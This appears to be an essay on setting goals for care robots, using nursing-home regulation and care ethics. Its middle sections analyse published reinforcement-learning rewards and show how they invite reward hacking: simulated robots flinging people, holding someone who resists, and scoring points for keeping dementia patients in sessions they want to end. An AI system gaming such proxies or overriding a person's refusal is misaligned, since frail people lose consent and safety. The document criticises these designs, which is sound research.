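# What Care Ethics and Nursing-Home Regulation Say About Goals for Care Robots

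## Care robots and the written goals of human care

A care robot is a physical machine that helps care for a dependent person by lifting, feeding, washing, guiding, monitoring or keeping company. Most of the people care robots serve are old, and many have dementia. Engineers have to decide what the robot should achieve and what it must never do in the process, and write both down in a form a machine can follow. Human carers have worked under written goals for decades. Philosophers have described good care, legislators have defined restraint, neglect and consent, and governments send inspectors into nursing homes to check compliance. Whether these descriptions and rules can serve as goals for a robot depends on how exact they are and how well they have worked for human carers.

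### Kinds of care robot

Japan has the best figures on care robots. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific centre (APARC), sorts the machines common in Japanese nursing homes into transfer aids, mobility robots, and systems for monitoring and communication. The last group includes both companion robots and bed sensors, which do very different jobs. General-purpose humanoids have arrived since.

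A transfer robot moves a person between bed, wheelchair and toilet, or takes part of the load while a carer does so. The best-known product is Hug, a wheeled frame with padded arms from the Japanese manufacturer FUJI. テクノエイド協会's *介護テクノロジー等の試用貸出事業 機器情報*, a Japanese catalogue of care technology, reports sales of about 6,000 units across the series and lists a new model, on sale since March 2026 for 1.03 million yen. A carer operates Hug, and the person being moved must be able to sit on the edge of a bed, hold on with the upper body and understand instructions, which rules out many of the frailest. The trade magazine All About Industries calls Hug a disappointment because, in tests in Japanese care homes, it was slow and awkward to move and many residents found the lift uncomfortable. No robot yet does the whole transfer alone outside a laboratory. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports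 in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) that AIREC, a humanoid robot from Waseda University and partners, has lifted a 15-kilogram dummy from bed to wheelchair.

Mobility robots help people stand up and walk, including to the toilet. The same Phoenix report mentions the Tianshu and Tianji machines from the Shenzhen company Zuowei, whose advertised functions include help with walking. It adds that nursing homes and community centres in several parts of China are trying out similar products.

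Monitoring devices alert staff when a resident has left the bed or fallen. Most are stationary sensors. The Kobe daily 神戸新聞 (2026), in *川重が高齢者見守りロボットの実証実験始める*, reported in November that Kawasaki Heavy Industries had begun testing a mobile version, its Home LEO robot, in a care home in the city. The robot is meant to detect falls and signs of illness, and the company hopes to sell it from fiscal 2028.

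Companion robots talk, play music and lead games. The largest Australian deployment finished in April 2026, when the provider mecwacare placed 22 humanoid robots called Abi across all its homes in the state of Victoria, as the trade outlet HelloCare reported in *Australia’s largest rollout of humanoid companion robots signals new era* (2026). The homes have more than 1,500 residents, or nearly seventy per robot. mecwacare claimed in its press release, *Australia’s largest rollout of humanoid companion robots transforms aged care* (2026), that the rollout was transforming care, but researchers are still gathering evidence. In California, a nurse-led team is studying Abi in a memory-care unit, and its principal investigator told UC Davis Health (2026) that the field needs evidence on how such technology might extend care.

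General humanoids are the newest and least settled kind of care robot. At Shenzhen Nursing Home in China, Li, Chen and Yu watched humanoids lead tai chi and recite poetry while a wheeled model delivered supplies and folded clothes (*How large is China's companion robot market?*, 2026). None of these tasks involves holding a frail person. In Japan, the start-up donut robotics announced that its two-legged robot "cinnamon" had been in experimental use at a nursing home since July (*Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model*, release on APOC Wire, 2026). The company says that the robot can patrol and that work on answering nurse calls is only beginning.

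An instructive example of a care robot outside institutions is Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper, made by the American company Hello Robot. O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, visited a couple in New Hampshire who have one on loan from a university laboratory. It reminds Brian Marquis, who has dementia after a brain injury, to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine. *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that the project moved from the laboratory into homes in autumn 2025. O'Brien adds that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and that one that trips could injure a person who cannot get out of its way.

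The clearest picture of what carers use every day comes from a survey by Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省), *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). In autumn 2025 the ministry wrote to 19,606 care services of all kinds, and 6,875 replied. The first column below covers 2,565 residential and overnight services, and the second covers all respondents that had acquired the device.

| Type of device | Residential and overnight services that have it | Owners who still use it |
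|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 97.7% |
| Bathing | 26.2% | 96.8% |
| Transfer | 15.8% | 79.7% |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 87.0% |
| Communication | 2.9% | 80.1% |

Monitoring has spread quickly from 30.0% in fiscal 2022, and nine in ten users rely on it almost daily. About four-fifths of transfer and mobility device users who answered that question also use them almost daily, but nearly one in five owners of a transfer device has stopped using it altogether. Only about a third of services replied to the survey, and those keen on technology may have been more likely to reply. The ministry's categories are also broad and include plain sensors and bathing equipment that few people would call robots.

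Monitoring devices and carer-operated lifting aids are ordinary equipment in Japan, and some care homes there and elsewhere regularly use companion robots. Machines that lift a person without a carer's help, and humanoids that wash or dress people, have so far only been demonstrated.

### "Get Mrs A washed by nine"

People want different things from care robots. In the Japanese survey, 94% of the services that had acquired transfer devices did so to lighten the load on staff, and 46% to improve the quality of care. For communication devices, quality of care was the more common reason, named by 83%. Korean researchers found a similar split between care workers and older people, as The Korea Daily reported in *Care Robots* (2026). Among 115 nursing-home workers, demand was highest for help with moving and transferring residents. Among 104 older people living in the community, it was highest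 for safety, above all in the bathroom. Of these older people, 32% disliked the idea of a robot touching their body, and 30% worried that fewer people would visit them.

It helps to separate the parts of a goal before arguing about whose goal a robot should follow. Suppose Mrs A lives in a nursing home, has dementia and cannot wash without help. The morning sheet includes the line "get Mrs A washed by nine".

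The *objective* is what the carer is there to achieve, which she can do more or less well. Here it is that Mrs A should be clean, and presumably also warm, comfortable and unembarrassed, although the sheet mentions only the washing. A *constraint* is a limit that the carer may not cross for the sake of the objective. She may not scald Mrs A, hold her down, or leave the door open to the corridor. These limits aren't on the sheet either, because whoever wrote it took them for granted. The *specification* is the written or coded statement of objectives and constraints. It could be the sheet, the care plan behind it (the individual statement of Mrs A's needs, preferences and services) or, for a robot, the program. A *proxy measure* is something countable used in place of what people really want. In most homes it would be a tick in a box at 8:52. The tick is easy to collect and usually true, but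 a carer could also tick the box after a cold, frightening wash, or after no wash at all.

"By nine" is harder to classify. It could be a constraint, if a doctor is coming at nine, but it is more likely a preference of the kitchen staff. A carer who finds Mrs A asleep after a bad night will probably let her sleep, wash her at ten and make a note of it, because the carer knows roughly why the time was set. A robot can judge whether to wait only from what its programmer wrote.

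A robot that maximises points may override a resident's resistance if its programmer treats respecting that resistance as a preference rather than a constraint. Suppose the programmer awards 10 points for finishing Mrs A's wash by nine and none for finishing later, and deducts 4 points each time the robot carries on while she is pushing it away. If she resists twice, finishing by nine still earns 2 points, while waiting until ten earns none. The robot will therefore wash her against her will, despite the penalty meant to protect her. The programmer can prevent this with a constraint that removes every action that overrides her resistance from the robot's options, however many points those actions would earn.

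That rule is better for this morning, but it also has problems. Mrs A may push the robot away every morning for a week and end up with sore, infected skin. It is also unclear what counts as pushing away, since she might flinch at cold water and be content a moment later. How well a constraint protects her depends on how accurately its wording picks out the right cases, and finding that wording is most of the hard work in writing goals for care.

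The Marquis household has a small, real specification of this kind. The robot's care protocol for Brian hangs on the wall, where he and his wife can both read it. It contains exercise instructions, reminders about meals, medicine and the evening routine, and prompts for a quick wash. The robot gives the washing prompts only after he has walked into the bathroom, so it does not follow him around his flat telling him to wash.

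### Why look at human care

A robot's designer would like the robot to be in much the same position as Mrs A's carer. She acts on behalf of someone who often cannot complain, or whose complaints other people may put down to dementia. She works from instructions written by people who are not in the room. An inspector occasionally checks whether the home has followed the rules, and the home has reasons to look good on the day. Few other kinds of work combine these conditions with such intimate contact, and even fewer have such a long written record of definitions, disputed cases, revisions and failures.

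Written rules for human carers can be short because carers fill the gaps from their own experience, such as knowing what it is like to be cold and wet. A robot's designer cannot count on the robot to do this, so the parallel between carers and robots is inexact. But a rule that trained, well-meaning people persistently misread, or satisfied only on paper, is unlikely to work better when a machine takes it literally. The recorded failures of such rules may be more useful to an engineer than the ideals behind them.

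Care ethics, long-term-care law and robotics all bear on the question. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s, describes what good care is. It starts from relations of dependence instead of contracts between equals. Long-term-care law contains definitions that someone has had to enforce. Robotics provides the goals that engineers write today, some in plain language and some as formulas.

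### Nursing-home regulation in the United States

The American rules are the most useful legal source, mainly because the federal government publishes both the rules and detailed instructions for checking that homes follow them. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that Congress created in 1965 for older people and people on low incomes, pay for a large share of nursing-home care. Nearly all nursing homes want these payments, and they must meet federal requirements to receive them.

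The early requirements dealt largely with whether a home had the building, staff and policies to give care. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed to loosen them and met fierce opposition. The government then commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body within the National Academy of Sciences. In its 1986 report, *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, the institute's committee said that care in many homes was seriously deficient. It recommended that inspectors look at residents' condition and quality of life, and that every home assess residents in one standard way. Congress adopted much of this in the Nursing Home Reform Act, part of a budget law passed in December 1987.

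The Act led to several layers of rules, all of which apply to Mrs A's wash. At the top, the statute requires a home to help each resident attain or keep the highest practicable well-being. The federal agency that runs the two insurance programmes, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, issues regulations under the statute. One requires the home to give a resident who cannot manage alone the services she needs for grooming and hygiene. Another gives her the right to choose her schedule, including when she sleeps and wakes, so the "by nine" on the morning sheet is already open to challenge.

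Statute and regulations bind the home, while a long federal manual known as Appendix PP instructs the inspectors, who are called surveyors. It explains how to interpret each regulation, what to observe, whom to interview and which records to read. Surveyors, most of whom work for state agencies, arrive unannounced at least once every fifteen months. If they find a breach, they cite the home for a deficiency and grade it by how much harm it did or could do and how many residents it affected. The home must then submit a plan of correction. For serious or lasting breaches, the government can impose fines, stop payments for new residents or end the home's participation in the programmes.

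Each more concrete version of the goal is easier to check but further from what Congress had in mind. A surveyor can't observe "highest practicable well-being" during a visit, but can notice greasy hair or ask Mrs A whether anyone lets her sleep in. Regulators also compute quality measures from assessments that the homes themselves fill in, and these are even further removed from the care residents receive.

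England, Australia and Japan are useful comparisons because each has had to settle something that American rules treat differently or leave vague. England has a general statute on making decisions for adults who lack the legal capacity to decide for themselves. Australia regulates chemical and physical restraint together, as "restrictive practices". Japan also limits physical restraint in care homes, and it has by far the most experience using robots in them.

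## What happens when a care task is reduced to a target

The points in the example of Mrs A's wash were invented, but engineers who train care robots publish the real points they use. Readers can use these to calculate how many points a robot would gain by handling a person roughly or carrying on after a complaint. Nearly all of these robots have so far learned in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody and researchers can describe them frankly.

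### How a robot learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores what has just happened, and let the robot learn by trial and error which actions score well, usually in a simulator. At each step, the robot's program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action using a rule called the policy. After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The aim is to get the largest total reward over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point earned twenty steps from now adds about 0.36 to the total.

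Anything missing from the reward formula has no effect on the total reward. If two policies both get a person into a wheelchair but only one is gentle, a formula without a term for gentleness scores them equally, and training may well produce the rough one first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and treats it as an everyday practical problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the standard example of a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras.

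*Physical AI* (2026) lists four ingredients of an objective for a physical robot: task achievement, progress, safety cost and energy consumption. A person's wish to be left alone does not clearly fit any of them. Machine-learning researchers sort faulty rewards by technical mistake, such as giving the right ingredients the wrong weights. For care, sorting them by what happens to the person is more useful. A reward can leave out how the task is done, represent the person as an object, count distress as an error to correct, or give autonomy too little weight. A single design can have several of these faults.

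### Manner left out

When someone is moved from bed to wheelchair, the obvious target seems to be getting them into the chair. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained the humanoid AIREC to do this in simulation, using a jointed model of a human body 155 cm tall. For comparison, they also trained a simpler version that earned points for bringing its hands close to the body and for reducing the body's distance from the chair.

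With the wheelchair nearby, the simpler version typically threw the simulated person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh. Miller and colleagues then moved the chair further away, put an obstacle in between, and trained the robot five times from different random starting points. One of the resulting policies carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person overhead and behind the robot, a fourth flipped them through a full circle, and only the fifth succeeded. All the failures earned points for closing a distance, and the formula did not score them lower than a careful carry.

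The repair has three parts. The first is a reward for using the whole body. The designers marked eight points on the robot, including its chest, upper arms, forearms and hands, and five on the person, at the shoulders, thighs and waist. They paired each robot point with one on the person. The reward for each pair is roughly 1 − tanh(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the distance between the two points and *k* sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. It is near 1 when the points almost touch and near 0 when they are far apart.

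The second part is a gate on the reward for transport. Let *d* now be the largest distance between the robot's hands or forearms and their partner points on the person. The program multiplies the transport reward by

1 / (1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*k*)),

with distances in metres. This S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, is near 1 while the person lies in the robot's arms, exactly one half at 30 cm, and near 0 once they are well out of reach. A robot that throws the person therefore earns almost nothing for the flight.

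The third change is a hinted path, which earns the robot points for guiding the person past a hundred waypoints on a smooth curve around the obstacle, rather than only for nearness to the chair. Each waypoint has a tolerance of 25 cm, and the trained robot eventually leaves the curve where another route works better. With all three changes, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every run.

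There were other loopholes. When the robot earned points at every step for placing the person accurately, it rushed to the chair to collect points for longer and placed the person less accurately. Miller and colleagues now reward only the improvement from one step to the next, so the total depends on where the person ends up, not how long they have been there. They also had to limit the points for returning its arms to rest to cases where the person was still in the chair, because the robot could otherwise have earned them while pushing the person aside. Under some early policies, the robot pressed hard on the wheelchair, which was fixed in place in the simulator but would have tipped over in a real room.

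The designers paired the robot's hands with the person's left shoulder and thigh, and its arms with the right shoulder and thigh, because they judged that this would make the transfer more comfortable. That judgement is sensible and probably matters more than any of the weights. But the reward has no term for comfort or for the force on the person's body, so further training could find a less comfortable hold that scores just as well.

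When the real AIREC transferred the 15-kilogram dummy, it replayed movements recorded in simulation. Miller and colleagues loosely wrapped the dummy's wrists and knees together and ran the movements at a third of the recorded speed. The same recording did not always produce the same result, and some attempts failed. Holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away would require about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. The team considers safety the deeper obstacle, because there is no guarantee that a neural network won't respond to a small change in the situation with a dangerous movement.

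Engineers can also make the reward depend directly on how a task is done. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Peiros and colleagues, 2026) does this for rolling a patient from front to back, during which a twisted spine can cause paralysis. The reward includes a bonus of 200 for success and subtracts points for rolling too fast, using too much force, lifting the body off the ground, bending or twisting the spine, and moving an injured joint. In simulated tests on five models based on scans of real people, the policies rolled the body safely and successfully 70.2% of the time.

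Williams and colleagues found no accepted limit for spinal twisting in the medical literature, so they set their own at ten degrees in each direction. They define safety as a constraint in their problem statement, but in training they enforce it largely through penalties. A little more twisting can then raise the total reward if it brings the success bonus closer. The same mistake occurred in Mrs A's wash, where a 4-point deduction took the place of a limit.

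### The person as an object

*Into My Arms* calls the simulated person the "object", as it does the ball in an easier version of the task. This is normal for a paper on robot control, and the human model does have joints, a realistic shape and a varying weight, but it does nothing on its own. Williams and colleagues also assume a motionless, unresponsive patient, which suits an unconscious casualty better than most nursing-home residents.

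Miller and colleagues did make the body less passive in one experiment. At about one time-step in ten, the simulator pushed the person's chest at random with a force of 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms. The body itself weighed 11 to 33 kilograms. Robots trained this way learned a different hold, with the left hand wrapped over the person's shoulder and the body drawn in close to the robot's chest. The reward had no term for a tighter hold, but robots learned one because losing their grip also meant losing the points for transport.

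The team added the pushes to imitate spasms and tremors, and someone having a spasm in mid-air is safer in a firm grip. However, a frightened person struggling to be put down also pushes. The policy receives positions, speeds and joint forces but no information about why the body moved, so it has no basis for treating the two cases differently. The reward also gives no points for stopping and putting the person back on the bed. A robot could therefore learn to hold a resisting person without anyone having specified it. The discussion of physical restraint covers how the law treats such holding.

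Giving the simulated person their own policy helps less than one might expect. In *Learning to Assist*, Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated humanoids together, a helper and a weakened recipient, on recorded movements of one person helping another up from the floor, a chair or a bed. The helper's reward includes half of the recipient's reward, which rises as the recipient's head gets higher and, in the bed and chair scenes, as the recipient's own joints do less work. The recipient also earns points for reproducing the recorded movement of getting up. The training therefore represents people who are weak or unsteady, but not people who would rather stay in bed.

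Even this willing recipient did not always accept support. When Shibata and colleagues left out the ready-made movement skills with which they normally start training, only 19.1% of attempts counted as successes, and in most of those the recipient pushed itself up off the helper's waist instead. In another variant, without the reward for useful contact, a helper followed a noisy recording of hand movements so closely that it pressed the recipient down and made it fall.

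The variant without the contact reward also shows that a success rate can be misleading. An attempt counted as a success if both bodies stayed within half a metre of the recorded movement. In the bed and chair scenes, the variant succeeded in 97.7% of attempts, against 85.8% for the full design. With the recipient's maximum hip strength halved, the variant's rate fell to 27.7% and the full design's to 73.2%. Anyone choosing by the first pair of figures would have picked the design that worked less well for a frailer person.

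### Distress as an error

Robots that talk can make distress part of the reward, and several research groups have done so. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, designed an assistant that helps a person with dementia through everyday tasks such as picking three items from a shopping list. Both the robot and the person are simulated. The state consists of four yes-or-no entries, which record whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. The robot can say nothing helpful, encourage, hint ("Is there anything missing?") or give a direct instruction. Its reward has these weights:

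| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Subtask completed | +50 |
| Whole task completed | +20 |
| Subtask skipped after five failed attempts | −10 |
| Person is angry | −5 |
| Person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| Each further attempt | −1 |
| Each time-step | −1 |
| Subtask completed after encouragement | −1 |
| Subtask completed after a hint | −3 |
| Subtask completed after a direct instruction | −5 |

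The designers put the largest emotional penalty on anger so that the robot would deal with it first. They also count a subtask as complete only when all four entries are "no", so the robot can't collect its 50 points while the person is still angry or confused. Both choices are humane, but the design has no state for refusal. A woman who no longer wants to continue with the shopping list can appear only as angry or disengaged, and the robot treats either one as a problem to clear up before it can earn the 50 points.

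In the simulator, an angry person always stays angry unless the robot offers encouragement, which ends the anger 95% of the time, or gives up on the subtask. The robot cannot give up before the fifth failed attempt, and even its "no assistance" option restates the task. Suppose four attempts leave the person angry and the fifth, with encouragement, succeeds. The robot loses 7 points for each angry attempt and gains 47 for the success, so it still nets 19 points before discounting.

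In one of the published exchanges, the simulated person protests that they have already done the task and that "this is just annoying". The robot praises them and says it understands their frustration. Yuan and colleagues count this as an empathetic response, and its tone is empathetic. But the person may already have done the task, and a good carer would have checked whether they had.

Physiotherapy raises a similar difficulty, since some exertion is the purpose of the exercise. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, trained a humanoid to lead arm exercises for people recovering from injuries such as a fracture or stroke. The robot decides how many repetitions to ask for in each of 18 sets. After every third set it asks how the exercise felt, and a language model turns the answer into a score from 0 to 10, on which 3 means moderate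 effort. To build a simulated patient, the researchers had 33 health professionals, nearly all of them physiotherapists or occupational therapists, act out how their patients behave. The reward for each set is

0.8 × (repetitions achieved / repetitions expected)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)²/α),

where α is 3 for exertion scores between 3 and 8. A report of pain thus enters the formula as a squared deviation from a set point, and so does a report that the exercise was too easy.

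The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 allow extra repetitions to offset higher exertion. If a patient does 20% more repetitions than expected, the first term grows by 0.8 × (1.2² − 1) = 0.352. If exertion also rises from 3 to 5, the second term falls by 0.2 × 4/3 = 0.267. The harder session therefore scores 0.085 higher, before Bettosi and colleagues rescale the total. The extra repetitions would still raise the score up to an exertion of about 5.3.

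This exchange never takes place in training, because the simulated patients never do more repetitions than expected, however many the robot requests. Requesting too many only raises their exertion, so in the simulator the reward discourages overwork more than one would expect from the formula alone. Real patients may well do extra repetitions to please the robot, and then the rate of exchange would matter.

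A more immediate problem is that the policy does not receive the patient's exertion score as an input, although the score shapes the reward during training. Its inputs are the set number, the patient's general tolerance for exertion and the repetitions they have recently managed. If a patient says that the exercise hurts, the robot's next instruction stays the same unless they also slow down. On simulated bad days, the robot asked patients with average or high tolerance for about one repetition more than they could do. Bettosi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot often overexerts tired patients, and attribute this to its lack of information about how the patient was doing before the session.

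### Autonomy at too low a price

The dementia assistant was designed to give as little help as would work, to keep people engaged and preserve their independence. The penalty therefore rises from encouragement to direct instruction, but the steps are small compared with everything else in the table. A direct instruction that works earns the robot 50 − 5 = 45 points, and a hint that works earns 47. A single extra attempt, including its time-step, cancels that 2-point advantage exactly. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Yuan and colleagues use, waiting one step also takes 2.35 points off the value of the 47.

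A hint often has to be followed by another attempt. In the simulator, a confused person stays confused 60% of the time after a hint, but only 5% of the time after a direct instruction. Still, the learned policy gave hints to people who were only confused. It gave direct instructions to people who were forgetful, or both forgetful and confused.

The policy with the best average return offered a hint even to someone who was not forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, although leaving them alone carries no penalty. The simulator's probabilities explain why. Without help, such a person has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next step, 30% of becoming confused, 5% of becoming angry and 20% of becoming disengaged. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 37%. A hint removes the first two risks and raises the chance to 76%. Counting only the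 next step, a hint is worth about 36 points and silence about 19. On that basis, the penalty for a hint would have to exceed 25 points, instead of 3, before leaving the person alone scored higher.

This is partly because the simulator underestimates what people can do unaided. But carers are also tempted to help too much, for similar reasons, as when they button a cardigan for someone who could do it slowly. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), by contrast, describes a medicine-management robot for people with dementia whose design follows an occupational-therapy framework in which the helper adapts support to what the person needs. The developers tested it with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so its effect on the independence of people with dementia is not yet known.

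The harshest penalty for a person's choice is in the scoring of a robot for reminiscence therapy, in which someone with dementia talks about the past with the help of photographs or music. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtract 200 points if a session stops early and add 15 if it runs to the end. They trained the robot in a simulation that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed in *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy*. In that simulation, if the person is confused or unhappy twice in a row, the robot must let them choose whether to continue, change the topic or stop. A session ends after 50 rounds, after 15 topics, or when the person chooses to stop, so an early stop means that the person has asked to stop.

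In the worst possible round, the person is unhappy, confused and silent, and the robot loses 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 7.5 points. Twenty-six such rounds lose it 195 points, which is still less than the 200-point penalty for one decision to leave. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, fifty of the worst rounds in a row lose only about 138 points, so a full-length session in which the person is unhappy, confused and silent throughout scores higher than one that the person ends straight away.

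The penalty may do some good in the simulation. The robot cannot withhold the choice there, so it can avoid the 200-point penalty only by preventing the bad moments that lead to it, for instance by comforting the person or explaining a question. The 2021 version had no penalty, and its designers introduced the choice to give the person "a sense of control". With the penalty, a robot with more freedom could also score well by wording the choice so that people carry on.

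Something similar has already happened by omission. Zhao and colleagues also built a version in which a language model conducts the conversation from a fixed table that assigns an action to each of the 18 possible states. The instructions list offering a choice as one of the actions, but the table never assigns it, and the model is forbidden to invent its own actions. The person can still say that they want to stop, but the robot has no prescribed way of acting on it. The same paper measures "persistence" as the share of sessions lasting at least 40 rounds, and treats a higher share as better. Counting early departures as failures means taking a position on whether people should be able to end a session whenever they like, which is a question of consent and refusal.

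### The designers' reply

Designers can fairly object that they revise rewards all the time and that these are early simulations. None of these formulas has harmed a resident. Most of *Into My Arms* describes its reward revisions, and its team says that human trials must wait for stronger motors, touch sensing over the robot's whole body and better safety guarantees. Bettosi and colleagues present their weights as adjustable and plan to add objective signs of fatigue. Yuan and colleagues warn that a higher return need not mean better care, and they want dementia specialists and people with Alzheimer's disease to test the assistant.

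The reply is convincing for failures that someone will notice. Anyone who watches a robot fling a person over its head can see that the reward is wrong, even without a theory of care. The reply is much weaker for a robot that prompts people who need no prompting, or keeps them talking longer than they would like, because these failures show up in the results as high returns and long sessions. A designer who takes those results as success has no reason to revise anything.

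Checking a reward's arithmetic before training would catch some of these cases. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars and found several common patterns of faulty design. The calculations above are similar and use only figures the designers published, such as the reward weights, the discount factor and the simulator's probabilities.

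A more systematic remedy is to ask people about the trade-offs directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) notes that even experts commonly set rewards by trial and error, and proposes deriving the weights from a series of "would you rather" questions. Each question is chosen to narrow down the weights that fit the answers so far. A patient might have to choose between ten repetitions at moderate effort and twelve that hurt a little. This would let the patient see how the physiotherapy reward weighs repetitions against pain, and object if they disagree.

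The method still depends on who answers the questions, and a therapist, a daughter and the person receiving care may answer differently. It also adds the weighted terms together, so a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on almost any other. Someone who thinks no number of completed subtasks makes up for overriding a refusal cannot express that as a weight and needs a constraint instead.

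## How care ethics defines good care

A designer deciding whether to treat a care robot's goal as a weight or a constraint needs an account of what care is for. Care ethics offers several, by philosophers and social scientists who wrote about mothers, nurses and patients. They disagree about how much of good care anyone can write down.

### From justice to care

Care ethics began as an objection to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which dominated the field in the 1970s. Kohlberg ranked people by how they reasoned about dilemmas, with reasoning from universal principles of justice at the top. In his best-known dilemma, a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife must decide whether to steal it.

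The American psychologist Carol Gilligan compared how two eleven-year-olds, a boy and a girl, answered a moral dilemma about stealing. Vosman's *Ethics of care* explains that the boy ranked the value of life above the law against stealing. The girl thought about the people involved, including whether the pharmacist had someone he cared for. Her answer scored lower on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that the girl was working on how these people could go on responding to one another's needs, which was a different problem from the boy's, and that she had not failed at his.

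In *The ethic of care*, Gilligan (2013) wrote that psychologists had mistaken problems in their own framework for problems in women. She does not think that women care by nature, and calls the different voice she described "a human voice". The political theorist Joan Tronto also wanted a theory of care that did not rest on a difference between the sexes, and began to sketch one in *Beyond Gender Difference*.

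*Toward a Feminist Theory of Caring* (Tronto and Fisher, 1990) defines care very broadly, as whatever people do to keep their "world" going and in good repair, with the aim of making life there as good as it can be. People's surroundings belong to this world as much as their bodies and selves do, so both mending a roof and washing someone's back count as care. Making art, marketing a product and seeking pleasure generally do not.

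Tronto (2008), in *Defining Care*, an extract from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, narrows the meaning of "care". She mostly excludes protection, because protection starts from the harm others may do, while care starts from what a person needs. She also requires both caring work and a caring disposition. A nursing-home employee who checks vital signs only as a job does caring work but does not care in this stricter sense.

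### The phases of care in one wash

Tronto and Fisher divide care into four phases. Tronto paired each phase with a moral quality and later added a fifth phase. Mrs A's morning wash can fail in any one phase even if the others go well.

*Caring about* means noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it, which takes attentiveness. Suppose Mrs A has begun to sweat at night, and the skin under her breasts is sore by morning. The staff are willing to treat it, know how to, and would stop if they hurt her, but nobody has looked. The morning sheet doesn't help because it predates the sweating.

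*Taking care of* means accepting responsibility for the need and working out what to do. This phase fails if the night carer sees the sore skin but assumes the day shift will deal with it, and the day shift thinks the night carer has told the nurse. The phase also includes finding money, staff and supplies, so a manager who never orders the right cream fails at it too. Tronto warns that people who pay for care often feel no need to check how it turns out.

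*Care-giving* is the hands-on work, and it takes competence. A kind carer who knows about the sore skin can leave Mrs A contented but still dirty. Inadequate washing seems to be common. *Not as simple as it seems* (2023) reports observations of 50 bed baths and 50 showers in eight nursing homes. Carers failed to adequately clean every body part the observers checked at least 88% of the time. They skipped most areas or only sprayed them with water, and they kept using soiled cloths in all 50 bed baths. The observers most often traced the failures to poor training, poor facilities or both, so much of the blame lies with those responsible for training and facilities. Tronto still treats competence as a moral matter. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) quotes her refusal to let carers excuse incompetence by pointing to a code of professional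 ethics.

*Care-receiving* is the person's response to the care, and the matching quality is responsiveness. This time the carer has noticed the sore skin, taken responsibility for it and cleaned it properly, but Mrs A cries out whenever the cloth touches her. The carer finishes, records the wash and washes her the same way the next day. Tronto's own example is a woman with limited mobility who would rather feed herself, although the volunteer who brought her meal could feed her faster and has another client waiting.

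Responsiveness is easy to confuse with skill at getting someone to go along. *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) examined *Bathing Without a Battle*, a training video widely used in dementia services, and noted that its assumptions about refusal had received little critical attention. A carer who warms the room and sings may be responding to Mrs A's distress, but she may also have found a quieter way to finish the bath.

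The later phase, *caring with*, concerns a whole society. Pirni and colleagues describe it as citizens looking after one another together and coming to trust that care will be there when they need it. The matching qualities are trust and solidarity. Mrs A may get an excellent wash on Tuesday but have no reason to count on the next one, because her carer is leaving on Friday over poor pay.

The tick at 8:52 records only that somebody did the hands-on work, which is one phase of care. Separating the phases helps to find where care went wrong, and the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe has based a design method on them.

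### Attention, dependency and adjustment

In *Caring* (1984), the philosopher of education Nel Noddings describes *engrossment*, an open attention in which the carer takes in how things are for the other person before classifying the problem. Engrossment comes with *motivational displacement*, in which the carer's energy shifts from her own projects to the other person's needs. *Feminist Ethics*, a chapter in the open textbook *Introduction to Ethics*, includes Noddings's example of a crying infant. The parent first shares the feeling that something is wrong and offers comfort, and only then works out what the matter is. Mrs A's carer would likewise take a flinch as a sign that something is wrong before deciding whether cold water or dementia explains it.

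Noddings and Tronto disagree about what caring is. Noddings describes it as a relation between two people and as "essentially nonrational". Tronto calls it a practice, in which thought and action serve an end, and she rejects the mother and child as its model. On Tronto's account, people can discuss that end, criticise how others pursue it and write part of it down, whereas on Noddings's, written goals can do little more than leave carers time to respond. Tronto's view fits a nursing home better, since one carer there may wash several people before breakfast and hand over to another carer at two o'clock.

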